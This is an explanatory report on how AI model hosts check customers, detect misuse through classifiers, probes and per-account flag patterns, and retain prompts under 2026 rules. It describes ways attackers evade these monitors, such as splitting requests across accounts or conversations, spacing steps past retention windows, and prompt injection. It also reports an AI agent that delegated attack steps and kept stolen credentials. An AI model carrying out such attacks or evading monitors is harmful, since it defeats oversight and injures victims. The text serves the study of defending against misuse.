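A provider rarely has any reason to record its customers' nationality. It may know a customer's billing address and the apparent location of their connection, but these don't reliably show nationality. A French engineer in Texas would have an American address, card and connection, while an American on holiday in Paris would appear to connect from France.

Business customers are harder still to check, because a company's account can serve thousands of people. To comply with an order like June's, the bank in the earlier example would have to know the nationality of every employee who used the model and every account holder who typed a question into the chatbot. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies might also have to control indirect access, through internal tools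 and autonomous agents that pass data to a restricted model. A foreign employee might use such a model without knowing it, for instance if a sales program switched automatically to the newest version.

The order also made no allowance for errors. Suppose a provider has a million users, half of them foreign, and its check wrongly passes 1% of the foreigners. That would be a good result for most screening systems, but 5,000 people would still have access the order forbade. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The company had started checking identity documents two months earlier, but only in certain cases, and it could not have checked everyone's passport in one evening.

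Nationality checks may still be possible. The order gave no notice, and Anthropic, which publicly disagreed with it, chose the safest way to comply. With several months to prepare, a provider could ask for a passport before granting access to one model. Gizmodo reported speculation that Anthropic might use its new identity checks, run by a company called Persona, to offer the restricted models only to people who could prove US citizenship. Business customers would then have to check the citizenship of their own staff and users or deny them access.

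A short list of organisations is much easier to check. The government was able to approve Mythos 5 for selected US organisations four days before it lifted the controls because the organisations were few and Anthropic already knew who they were. Even so, an American organisation can employ foreigners, and Glasswing has many foreign partners. Anthropic has announced that it is extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

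Even a perfect nationality check would not have dealt with the government's apparent worry, because an American can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreigner can, and a foreign intelligence service can use an American's stolen account. Nationality is a poor guide to whether a person will misuse a model, though it may be a reasonable basis for keeping technology from a particular state.

### Making the checks a legal duty

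The hosts and developers have largely designed these checks themselves. Egan and Heim argued in 2023 that compute providers, the companies that rent out the chips AI models run on, should have know-your-customer duties. In January 2024 the US government proposed customer identification rules for cloud infrastructure providers.

The case for a legal duty rests partly on the provider's position. Anyone who needs a great deal of computing power and doesn't own it has to rent it, usually from one of a few large companies. Those companies already have contracts with their customers and bill them, and they can switch the machines off. Another reason is that a law would bind every provider, whereas one that chooses to ask awkward questions may now lose business to a competitor that doesn't.

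Checking customers who rent chips serves a different purpose from checking customers who call a model. Someone who rents thousands of chips may be training a new model, or running an open-weight model with its refusals removed. The provider normally can't see what the machines are computing, so it relies heavily on the customer's identity and stated purpose. Large rentals also involve few customers and a lot of money, so a provider can afford to examine each customer closely.

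A host that sells calls to a model has far more customers, and many of them spend very little. Strict checks on all of them would be slow and expensive. The host can also examine prompts and outputs where its agreements allow, so it doesn't have to settle everything at sign-up. But a customer can do harm with a few requests, and a threshold based on spending or computing power would miss it. The model's capability is a better trigger for strict checks. Anthropic's division between Fable and Mythos already works roughly this way.

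A law written for chip rental could fail to cover most use of hosted models. If it applied only above a certain amount of computing power, it would cover neither a bank with a modest chatbot nor a criminal who needed a few hundred answers.

### Privacy, cost and shell companies

Identity checks make people hand over sensitive documents to use what is becoming an everyday tool. Gizmodo described a fear that companies under government pressure could arbitrarily force people to prove their identity before going online. The June order made this fear more plausible, because a list of verified nationalities would have given Anthropic what it needed to comply. Dissidents and journalists might reasonably not want to be on such a list.

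A provider can limit its requests for documents to customers it has a reason to check. Particular warning signs can trigger Anthropic's checks, so many users may never face one. A verification company can confirm that a person passed without giving the provider a copy of the passport. Most of what a cloud host needs to know about a business, such as its registration and directors, is often public. But selective checks are hard on the people selected. EconoTimes reported users' complaints about interrupted work and support pages that kept redirecting them.

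Cost is a stronger objection to checking every customer than to checking only some. Someone has to read the documents, trace the owners and repeat the work when a company changes hands, which would be hardest on small providers and small customers. Customers also have to do work of their own. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to work out which users, business units and countries had access to the restricted models, and to trace every tool that could call them. Matching the depth of the check to the risk spares ordinary customers most of these costs, but it works only if the provider can identify the risky cases. That is easier for a model like Mythos than for a general-purpose one.

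Shell companies are the hardest problem. A barred group can register a new company in a supported country, appoint a local director and put the shares in the name of someone it trusts. The company's documents will be genuine, and if the provider closes the account, the group can register another company.

Checks still make it slower and more expensive to hide who is behind an account, particularly if the provider asks for the real owners and compares directors, addresses and payment details across accounts. They also create records that investigators can use. A large multinational with auditors and a reputation to protect may obey an ownership rule, because hiding a subsidiary would be riskier than using another model. An intelligence service or a determined criminal group has much less to lose, and the provider's best chance of catching it comes once it starts using the model.

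## Detecting misuse in customer traffic

Once a customer starts using a model, the host can judge the account by its requests. Hosts score individual requests, then look at how the scores add up for each account.

### From a score to a decision about an account

A classifier usually outputs a kind of harm and a level of severity or confidence. A host that sets a low threshold for blocking stops more harmful requests but also more innocent ones. It can reduce this trade-off by blocking only the clearest cases and flagging the doubtful ones without interrupting the customer. It then counts each account's flags, looks for patterns in them, and gives the most suspicious accounts a slower, more careful review.

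Microsoft has published the fullest description of such a system. In April 2026 it listed four steps for the models it sells directly:

1. Content classification: classifiers look for harmful text and images in prompts and outputs, and rate their severity.
2. Abuse pattern capture: algorithms score a customer's usage by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether the behaviour looks deliberate. Repeated jailbreak attempts, which try to get round a model's refusals, raise the score.
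3. Review and decision: another AI model may check a sample of the suspicious prompts and outputs. An employee may take over if that model isn't confident enough.
4. Notification and action: once Microsoft has confirmed enough abuse, it emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem.

Microsoft had used the same four steps in 2025 for its Azure OpenAI service. It doesn't publish the thresholds or the weight it gives each factor. Secrecy makes sense because an abuser who knew the limit was, say, ten flags a day would stop at nine. But it also prevents outsiders from checking how accurate the system is.

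In April 2026 AWS described the early steps more briefly. Its classifiers labelled each prompt or output with a type of harm and a confidence level, and AWS used the results to find recurring behaviour. It said it did not store prompts or outputs on Bedrock, so it must have tracked this behaviour without keeping the text. By November AWS had removed the description and told Bedrock customers only that it may use automated mechanisms to detect violations. The older wording also appears in AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*, which covers customised versions of Amazon's Nova models.

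AWS now also runs "offline" abuse detection on stored traffic for OpenAI's closed models and the Claude Fable models. No customer is waiting for the result of an offline check, so a host can use a larger classifier and compare conversations from different days.

Google Cloud's process depends on the model. For most of its own models, it runs classifiers and may log prompts if the classifiers detect something suspicious. It is stricter with one model, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), for which it may log all prompts and outputs and convert them into anonymised "shingles" to analyse usage patterns. In computing, shingles are short overlapping pieces of a text that a program can compare to find near-copies without anyone reading the originals. Third-party models designated "Advanced AI" are subject to the full logging described earlier.

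Developers that serve customers directly detect misuse in much the same way. Google's *Abuse monitoring*, which covers its direct Gemini API, describes automated scanning followed by manual checks on projects that keep looking suspicious. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older statement, describes tracking violations by user and by customer, with thresholds that trigger automatic action or a review. Staff also audited the classifiers regularly.

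### What a customer can switch off

By default, Microsoft's filters block text of medium severity or above and images of low severity or above, but customers can change this. According to Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, written for the older version of the Foundry portal, customers could turn filtering off entirely for some pay-per-use models with a toggle. If they called such a model through an interface other than Microsoft's standard one, there was no filtering unless they added it themselves. Microsoft might charge separately for filtering, which gave customers a small reason to do without it.

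Many customers have good reasons to weaken a filter. A company that moderates an online forum has to feed hateful posts to the model to classify them, and a crime writer needs the model to describe violence. Turning the filter off is therefore not especially suspicious.

Even at their strictest settings, the main filters leave large gaps. None of Microsoft's four categories of harm covers fraud, so a polite request for a fake login page may not trigger any filter. Microsoft also offers a classifier for jailbreak attempts, but it is optional. Stopping the fake login page depends mostly on the model refusing the request and on abuse monitoring.

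Abuse monitoring is separate from the filter and keeps running when the filter is switched off. A customer who wants the monitoring changed has to apply to Microsoft, which sets stricter conditions for some advanced models. If Microsoft agrees, its employees stop reviewing that customer's content, which Microsoft acknowledges may make detection less accurate.

Bedrock customers can choose not to use Guardrails, but AWS's own abuse detection still applies. Google lets customers adjust some of Gemini's filters. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* describes another layer, for child sexual abuse material and copyrighted text, that customers cannot adjust.

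### Images of child sexual abuse

Hosts can detect known images of child sexual abuse more reliably than most other harmful content. Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes, which are short codes computed from images that people have already identified as abuse. A host computes a hash for each image it receives and checks it against these lists. Some hashing methods can also match resized or slightly altered copies. A match is strong evidence because a person has already examined the original.

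Matching finds only images that are already on the list, so it misses any image a model has just generated. To detect new images, a host needs a classifier, which makes more mistakes than matching does.

AWS changed how it handles child sexual abuse images during 2026. In April it checked the images that customers sent to Bedrock and said it would block any apparent abuse material. By November it was also checking the images that models produced, but said only that it "may" block the request. It had also reserved the right to store and review flagged images, solely to determine whether they showed abuse. AWS may have added this review because a newly generated image has no match on any list of known images, so someone has to look at it. AWS may report what it finds to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that receives such reports.

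Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a classifier that Google runs on the images in every request to an Anthropic model on the platform. The classifier is separate from Anthropic's filters and does not examine outputs. Claude replies in text, so no images go unchecked, but written sexual content about children has to be caught by other means.

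When AWS blocks an image, it returns an error code. Google instead returns the code that normally means success and includes the reason for the block in the response. A customer whose software checks only for error codes could fail to notice that an end user had uploaded such an image through Google.

### Why most flags are wrong

Because serious misuse is rare, even a very good classifier can flag far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a host receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but a classifier this accurate would be good by current standards.

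The classifier flags 99 of the 100 harmful requests. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, which is about 10,000. Only 99 of the about 10,100 flags are correct, so a host that suspended an account after every flag would be wrong about 99% of the time.

A second check greatly reduces false flags. If a slower classifier examined only the flagged requests, and it also caught 99% of the harmful ones and cleared 99% of the harmless ones, about 98 true flags and 100 false ones would remain, so roughly half would be right. This assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, but classifiers trained on similar data tend to misclassify the same requests.

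Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used this approach to protect Claude against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In one version, a small classifier screened all the traffic and passed about 10% of it to a classifier three times the size. This took less than a fifth of the computation that a single large classifier needed. In the final version, they replaced the small classifier with a probe, a small program that reads the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text. That version used about one-fortieth as much computation as the single large classifier.

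They also ran the final system on Anthropic's live traffic without letting it block anything. It flagged 0.05% of exchanges, while an earlier system had refused 0.38%. Flagging less could mean missing more misuse, but testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking the system and none found a method that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions. At a false-flag rate of 0.05%, the host in the example would still get about 5,000 false flags, and only 2% of its flags would be right. For half of them to be right without a second check, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 100,000.

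Requests about cyberattacks are harder to classify than requests about weapons of mass destruction, because defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that researchers at Reflection AI built for one of the company's models. They trained it on over a million labelled sections of conversations in which an AI agent carried out a task. Each section contained a single request, action or explanation, so the probe could learn to flag a harmful request but not the refusal that followed it.

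The probe detected 93.1% of harmful sections in conversations held back from training. Kimi K3, a general-purpose model given the same sections to judge, detected 72.7%. Both were set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a separate calibration set. With an extra processor to run it, the probe reduced the monitored model's output speed by 0.6%, so slowdown is no longer much of an argument against checking every word.

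The probe's accuracy depends heavily on the traffic. At the same setting, it flagged 5.44% of the harmless conversations in the main test but only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source. Even that lower rate would produce 5,600 false alarms in a million such sessions. On single requests about hacking techniques, the probe caught 78.7% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 5.73% of the harmless ones. These scores may somewhat overstate its accuracy, because an AI judge supplied the labels and Alfano and colleagues left out sections that the judge could not settle, which were probably the hardest ones.

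### What counting by account adds

A host can get more out of the same flags by grouping them. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 10,000 accounts with 1,000 requests each. An ordinary account expects one false flag (0.1% of 1,000). If false flags occur at random, the number per account follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, and the chance of five or more is

1 − e⁻¹ × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24) ≈ 0.4%.

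If the host reviews every account with at least five flags, it will look at about 37 innocent accounts instead of 10,000 false flags. If all 100 harmful requests came from one account, that account will have about 100 flags and be at the top of the list. The host could raise the threshold to ten flags, which an ordinary account has about a one in nine million chance of reaching.

The method fails if the same 100 requests come from 100 accounts. Each of these accounts then has about two flags, one true and one false, but many innocent accounts also have two. With a threshold of five flags, the host would expect to find only two of the 100 guilty accounts, along with about 36 innocent ones. Real campaigns do spread their requests over many accounts.

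Large customers can exceed a limit on flagged requests without misusing the model. If a bank's chatbot sends a million requests and the detector wrongly flags about 1,000 of them, the bank will exceed any threshold suited to a small account. The host therefore has to look at the share of requests flagged rather than the number.

| Account | Requests | Harmful requests | Expected flags | Share flagged |
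|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary small customer | 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Small customer who sent all the harmful requests | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10% |
| One of 100 accounts that split them | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Bank with no misuse | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Bank whose chatbot received all the harmful requests | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,099 | 0.11% |

Judging customers by the share of their requests that are flagged avoids wrongly suspecting the bank, but it also hides real misuse inside a large account. The same 100 harmful requests multiply a small customer's rate by 100 but raise the bank's by only about a tenth. An increase from 1,000 flags to 1,099 is about three times the normal random variation, so a host could in theory notice it, but a new feature in the bank's app could easily change the rate by more than that.

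Rates are also unreliable for accounts with few requests. A new customer with ten requests and one false flag has a rate of 10%, the same as the worst abuser in the table. A sensible rule would require both a minimum number of flags and an unusually high rate.

These calculations assume that every harmless request is equally likely to trigger a false flag, which isn't true. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which reports on Anthropic's earlier system, gives a false-positive rate of 1.5% on one set of chemistry questions and 26% on a harder set. A company that tutors advanced chemistry students could send 1,000 innocent questions like the harder ones and receive 260 flags, more than the abuser in the example. Larger classifiers raised fewer false flags. Until false flags are rare, comparing the tutoring company with the average customer would be misleading, so a host has to compare it with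 its own past traffic or with similar companies.

### Patterns beyond the count

Before there was a commercial market for large language models, Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020) proposed looking for misuse in customers' patterns of use, in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'*. Cloud companies then mainly sold tools such as face recognition, translation and speech generation. The researchers pointed out that anyone could build a surveillance system from these tools with a few clicks, without the provider knowing.

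One proposal is to look for "misuse indicators", signs in a customer's usage that justify a closer look. A customer who sends face-detection requests at a high rate, or whose images show many different people, may be running mass surveillance. One who searches for the same face in pictures from many places may be tracking someone. Some of these signs are easy to collect because providers already record transactions for billing. Providers also had crude limits, such as Amazon's cap of 100 faces per image.

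Indicators like these only work for misuse that someone has thought of. To catch other misuse, Javadi and colleagues borrowed a method from network security, where a sudden change in traffic can reveal an intruder. A provider would build a profile of each customer's normal use, then look for customers who depart from their own profile or differ from everyone else. It might also have to look across accounts, since people could use several together to extract private data from a model. Javadi and colleagues proposed this as a concept and did not test it.

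Javadi, Norval and colleagues tried two of the ideas in a follow-up, *Monitoring AI Services for Misuse*. They found that clustering, which groups similar items automatically, showed promise for estimating how many different people appeared in a customer's images. It could also group customers by how they used a service and pick out the unusual ones. They proposed judging every indicator by how sensitive its data is, how much it costs to run and how easily someone could evade it. These criteria are still reasonable for judging today's systems.

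The 2020 paper also identified two problems with monitoring under European law at the time. A provider might need explicit consent to process sensitive personal data for monitoring, but it could not tell whose data it had without processing it. Actively looking for illegal use might also cost the provider its protection from liability, so it might prefer to "play dumb". *Artificial Intelligence as a Service* (Cobbe and Singh, 2021) followed up with a legal analysis of providers' data protection duties and their liability for customers' illegal use. The large hosts have since written monitoring into their contracts, so they evidently don't regard ignorance as safer.

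Conversations with language models can reveal other signs of misuse. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for near-copies of requests that the model has already refused, and for sudden changes in what a user seems to want. In its example, a user asks a company's travel assistant for a hypothetical phishing email "for security testing", is refused several times, and gradually steers the assistant towards writing a real one. No single message is very alarming, but someone booking a flight has no reason to keep repeating a refused request.

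Pattern detection has the same weakness as rates, because unusual customers are not necessarily abusive. The Alan Turing Institute's *API Usage Pattern Monitoring* warns that a baseline may not account for legitimate variety, and that a skilled adversary can make malicious requests blend in with normal traffic. A patient abuser can send one suspicious request among hundreds of ordinary ones, so that no day's traffic looks unusual.

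### Misuse spread over several conversations

An abuser can also split a task across several conversations so that none looks harmful by itself. For example, someone building a phishing kit might ask for a login page in one conversation, a program that sends email in another, and a message about resetting a password in a third.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) compared three ways of detecting misuse, using 336 test scenarios that mixed attacks with ordinary conversations. The first detector judged each conversation separately. The second picked out the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's conversations and judged them together. The third, also called Magnet, kept a checklist for each user of the components that experts had listed as required for particular attacks, such as a form that captures passwords. It read only the model's outputs, ticked off each component that appeared,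 and flagged the user once the list for any attack was sufficiently complete.

| Detector | Share of attacks detected | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Each conversation separately | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% |

Most of the improvement came from looking across conversations at all, and Magnet's lead over the 20-message method was small. But Magnet was harder to evade. When the researchers flooded a user's history with 25 copies of one attack conversation, the 20-message method's detection rate fell from 59% to 43% because the copies pushed out other evidence, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. A checklist also needs very little storage, since the host can record that a component appeared without keeping the text.

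The figures in the last column of the table would be much worse in real traffic, because Isak and Dressman used a balanced test set. If half the scenarios were attacks, Magnet must have flagged about 3.6% of the harmless users, which would be about 360 of the 10,000 accounts in the earlier example. They also assumed that an attacker stays on one account. Magnet can detect only attacks that an expert has already broken down into parts.

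Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) point out in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that misuse, though rare in the world, is common in any test designed to study it. Popular scores such as F1, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of flags that were right, change with the proportion of attacks in the test. So they instead report how many attacks a monitor catches when it may flag no more than 10% of harmless conversations. This is a fairer comparison, but no large host could work with a 10% allowance, which would permit a million false flags in the example.

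One benchmark for misuse monitors has about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. In some, the user divides a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps. In others, the user is honest but the agent reads a document or email that contains hidden malicious instructions, which is called prompt injection. Researchers tested 17 versions of a monitor and scored each by how often it rated a harmful transcript as more suspicious than a harmless one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Monitors that judged what the agent did scored 0.95 on divided goals and 0.99 on prompt injection. Those that judged the content of the conversation scored only 0.52 on prompt injection. Prompt injection is also harder for a host to handle because the flagged account belongs to a victim.

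The monitors did much worse when they also had to flag misuse at the right time. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A flag on message 1 would interrupt a user who hasn't done anything wrong yet, while a flag on message 71 would come after the theft. On divided tasks, all 17 monitors were poor at flagging within the right period. A late flag is still useful for closing the account, but it doesn't help the people whose passwords were stolen.

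### What traffic cannot reveal

Some facts about a request, most importantly the customer's purpose, are not in the traffic, so better classifiers will not find them. In their training data, Alfano and colleagues classed some tasks, such as fixing a security flaw, as always harmless, and others, such as stealing passwords, as always harmful. They classed a large group in between, including network scanning and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), as harmful only if the user meant harm.

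In one test conversation, a user asks an agent to overwrite a billing database so that nobody can recover it, and describes this as routine work at the end of a contract. The probe flagged the request and Kimi K3 did not. The request is weak evidence of misuse because, although a saboteur might well disguise an attack this way, an administrator retiring an old system could write nearly the same words. To tell which it was, the host would have to ask the customer, or know from earlier checks what kind of business it is.

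Requests also usually don't identify the end user. Microsoft says its tool for finding abusive end users relies on information that customers choose to send with their requests. If the bank attaches a different code to each account holder's requests, the host can track each account holder separately and easily find the one behind 100 harmful requests. The code doesn't have to reveal anyone's name. But a dishonest customer could invent a new code for every request. AWS advises customers to watch for changes in how people use their applications, and the bank can do this better than AWS because it knows who its account holders are.

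The host rarely learns what happens to an output, such as whether a phishing email goes to a company's own staff as a test or to pensioners to defraud them.

The host can see slightly more when a customer runs an AI agent, because it sees the model's instruction to run a program or send a message. But the customer's software usually carries out the instruction and reports the result, and the host cannot check that report. Alfano and colleagues trained on some conversations in which another AI model had made up the results, because this was cheaper than building real systems for the agent to use. A customer can also make up results, so that a model responds as if it were in a harmless test environment. Or a customer can take half-finished code from a hosted model and complete it with a model on its own hardware, which the host cannot monitor.

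## Keeping and reading customers' prompts

A host can connect requests from different days only if it has kept something from each of them. Many businesses chose a cloud platform because it kept nothing. Under this arrangement, called zero data retention, the host discards prompts and outputs as soon as it has answered the request. In 2026 Anthropic began to require storage for its most capable models. Both Anthropic and the businesses that wanted nothing kept had good reasons for their positions.

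Stored text is a liability for the customer. A law firm's prompts may contain privileged advice, and a bank's may contain unpublished results. A thief can steal a stored copy, a court can demand it, and an unauthorized employee can read it.

With a checklist like Isak and Dressman's, a host would not have to keep the text of customers' prompts. But keeping the text lets the host run a new classifier over last month's traffic and have a person read a doubtful exchange before closing an account.

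### Exemptions at Microsoft and Google

Microsoft ordinarily keeps some suspicious traffic from the models it sells directly so that its staff can read it. The automated review that usually comes first stores nothing, but text for human review goes into a data store in the same geography as the customer's service. Microsoft's earlier documentation listed a maximum storage period of 30 days, but its current privacy page has no figure.

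Microsoft's reviewers can open text in this store only if the monitoring system has flagged it or it belongs to a suspicious pattern. They look up individual requests by number, from specially secured workstations, after a manager has approved the access. For services in the European Economic Area, the reviewers also work there.

Microsoft calls its exemption from this storage and review "modified abuse monitoring". Only "managed" customers, broadly those with a Microsoft account team, may apply. According to *Data Storage in Azure OpenAI Service* (Agustinmantaras, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, the remaining checks run in memory and leave no copy of the text. Approved customers can confirm the exemption in their Azure settings, where ContentLogging is set to "false".

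Under the exemption, Microsoft can still detect severe or recurring abuse and restrict the customer for it, but it can't review the flagged exchanges afterward. If a crime writer's violent text is flagged, for example, no reviewer can read it and clear the customer. Microsoft also can't search past traffic for uses of a newly discovered jailbreak. It may ask a customer with repeated flags to accept human review again to reduce the risk of suspension, but a customer whose legal duties forbid outside readers would find that hard to accept.

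Google can exempt some customers from its full logging of "Advanced AI" models, but OpenAI chooses which customers are exempt for its own models. Anthropic requires Google's customers to turn on retention for Claude's Covered Models. A customer who wants an exemption for either developer's models therefore needs that developer's agreement as well as Google's.

### Three sets of rules on Bedrock in 2026

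In April 2026 AWS described Bedrock's abuse detection as "fully automated". No person reviewed prompts or outputs, and AWS did not store them or share them with developers.

AWS changed this on 9 June for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To use either on Bedrock, customers had to select a setting called provider_data_share. AWS then shared their prompts and outputs with Anthropic, which kept them for up to 30 days. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* quotes AWS's warning that the data would leave its "data and security boundary". Three days later, Anthropic withdrew both models because of the export control order.

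AWS's June documentation was also inconsistent. AWS assured customers that nothing had changed for models released before Fable 5, but it gave one of those models, Claude Opus 4.8, as an example of a model whose data it retained. By October AWS had corrected the example and stated that it did not retain Opus 4.8 data, regardless of the customer's setting.

By the launch of Fable 5.1 at the start of September, AWS had taken over both storing and reviewing customers' prompts. According to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, a copy of AWS's announcement, AWS keeps prompts for up to 30 days and Amazon's staff handle the review, with no requirement to share anything with Anthropic. AWS applied the same rules to Fable 5.2 in November.

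AWS is less clear about how much of this traffic its staff may read. On its abuse detection page, it limits possible human review to traffic that its classifiers have flagged, but on its data retention page, it says it may review data "on any request". A cautious customer would assume the broader statement applies.

For OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps only the traffic its classifiers flag, again for up to 30 days, and analyses it automatically. Eligible customers can ask AWS to store nothing. In the earlier invented example, a classifier flagged about 10,100 of 10 million requests. AWS would store only the flagged requests under the OpenAI rule, but all 10 million under the Fable rule.

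The lighter OpenAI rule protects far more innocent traffic, but it fails against misuse split into requests that each look harmless. If the classifier flagged none of the three conversations behind the phishing kit described earlier, AWS would have no stored text to help it recognise the kit. AWS could still piece the conversations together for up to 30 days under the Fable rule.

### How Bedrock's retention settings work

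Bedrock customers choose a mode that sets the most storage they will permit. Each model has a minimum mode, and AWS refuses requests for that model from customers who permit less.

| Mode | What the customer permits |
|---|---|
| none | AWS writes no prompts or outputs to durable storage |
| default | The model's own retention policy applies; AWS may keep data for safety, but the developer receives none |
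| aws_review | AWS may keep data, and its staff may read it if the developer requires human review |
| provider_data_share (legacy) | AWS may also share data with the developer, which it does not currently do |

The modes are listed from least to most permissive, and each includes the ones before it. What AWS stores also depends on the model. If a customer selects aws_review and calls Opus 4.8, AWS keeps nothing, because that model doesn't require retention.

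Customers can set a mode for a whole account in one AWS Region, or for a single project within the account. A fifth value, inherit, means that the setting defers to the next level. AWS resolves them as follows:

effective mode = first value other than "inherit" in (project, account, model default)

Suppose the bank has set its account in the Frankfurt Region to none. A team of its programmers creates a project there, leaves it on inherit, and sends Fable 5.2 some code to review. AWS checks the project's setting first. Because it is inherit, AWS uses the account's setting, which makes the effective mode none. Fable 5.2 needs at least aws_review, so AWS refuses the request. Software can send requests to two addresses. On the newer one, bedrock-mantle, the list of models shows Fable 5.2 as unavailable and gives the retention mode as the reason. On the older one, bedrock-runtime, the programmers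 get an error called ValidationException.

The bank can fix this by setting the project to aws_review. The project's own value then takes precedence, and the account's other projects stay on none. But projects exist only on bedrock-mantle, so if the programmers' software uses bedrock-runtime, the bank has to change the setting for the whole account in that Region. The bank's own administrators may also have blocked the change, because AWS lets them forbid any mode other than none across all the organisation's accounts.

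If the bank lets AWS send requests to other Regions when Frankfurt is busy, AWS stores the text in whichever Region processed the request. Customers who chose provider_data_share in June can keep it, since it also satisfies the current requirement. AWS says that it does not support sharing with developers "today", but if it resumed sharing, those customers would already have given permission, so they have a reason to switch to aws_review now.

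### Anthropic's case for 30 days

Anthropic's June rule overrode earlier zero-retention agreements, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* noted. Anthropic predicted in a risk report that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*.

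Anthropic argues that its classifiers can detect espionage and data extortion campaigns only by comparing many requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that some of the misuse the company had seen involved stolen business credentials, which are hard to detect without watching for abnormal behaviour over time. Each of a thief's requests may look ordinary but still differ from what the account's owner usually sends.

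A case from Anthropic's September threat report, described in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), supports this argument. In an operation against roughly 50 organisations, an AI agent gave parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A classifier that saw only one agent's task could easily have missed the larger plan.

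The case for some storage is therefore good, but Anthropic has not shown that it needs 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out that Anthropic says only that detection takes "a meaningful period of time". A patient attacker can also plan around any fixed period. If an attack has four steps and the attacker leaves 12 days between them, the fourth comes 36 days after the first, when the host has already deleted the prompts from the first. An intelligence service may not mind waiting that long, though a criminal would lose money by the delay.

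Anthropic also limits access to the data it holds itself. By default, its staff cannot read retained conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them in particular circumstances, such as after an automated flag. The system logs each access, and the reviewers cannot alter the log. Anthropic deletes conversations after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires longer storage. It also promises not to train on business customers' data without permission.

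### Objections to the June rule

Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, made the fullest criticism in *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock*, published by Securosis. He argued that companies used Bedrock because it was a neutral platform where model developers never saw their data. Without that protection, they would be buying from Anthropic "with fewer features".

Farris also objected that Anthropic had become a sub-processor, the European legal term for a company that handles personal data on behalf of another processor, in this case AWS. A customer would need to amend contracts, update its list of sub-processors and reconsider its legal basis for each use. AWS gave customers no time to do this because it introduced the setting on the day the models came out. Anyone with a suitable key could turn on sharing for an entire account with one command. Amazon's logging service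 recorded such changes under a different name from other Bedrock activity, so a company's existing alarms might not go off.

AWS and Anthropic gave different accounts of where the data was. AWS said it left AWS's boundary, while Anthropic said that data from Bedrock stayed in AWS. Farris suggested that Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers might be reading the data inside AWS, but neither company had confirmed this in writing.

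Customers raised more specific problems in comments on Reddit. InfoQ quotes a German practitioner who called the rule "a deal breaker" and expected many European companies to agree. Another commenter handled health data, which US law allows a company to pass on only under a special agreement. The commenter's organisation had such an agreement with AWS but didn't know whether it could get one with Anthropic through Bedrock. The comments don't show how many customers shared these objections.

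CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data violated privacy rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. This overstates the law, which allows companies to store personal data if they have a legal basis and suitable contracts. Anthropic's customers instead described practical problems with notifying their own customers and rewriting contracts each time another company gained access to their data, and said that only staff with particular training or clearance could see some material.

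According to AI CERTs, The Verge and Reuters reported that Microsoft, which sells Fable, had removed it from the models its own employees could choose, pending a compliance review.

AWS's later change met Farris's objection about neutrality, because Anthropic no longer receives anything from Bedrock. It probably also removes the need for a separate health data agreement with Anthropic. But it does little for customers worried about the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data from US companies even if they store it abroad. Farris raised this concern about Anthropic, but it also applies to AWS, which is an American company too. AWS had no stored prompts to hand over in April, but now has up to 30 days of them for Fable customers.

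### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which moves the stored text into the customer's own cloud storage. Anthropic designed it with more than 100 customers, including members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that represents the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Help Net Security cautioned that these were large buyers who had chosen to take part, not a sample of the market.

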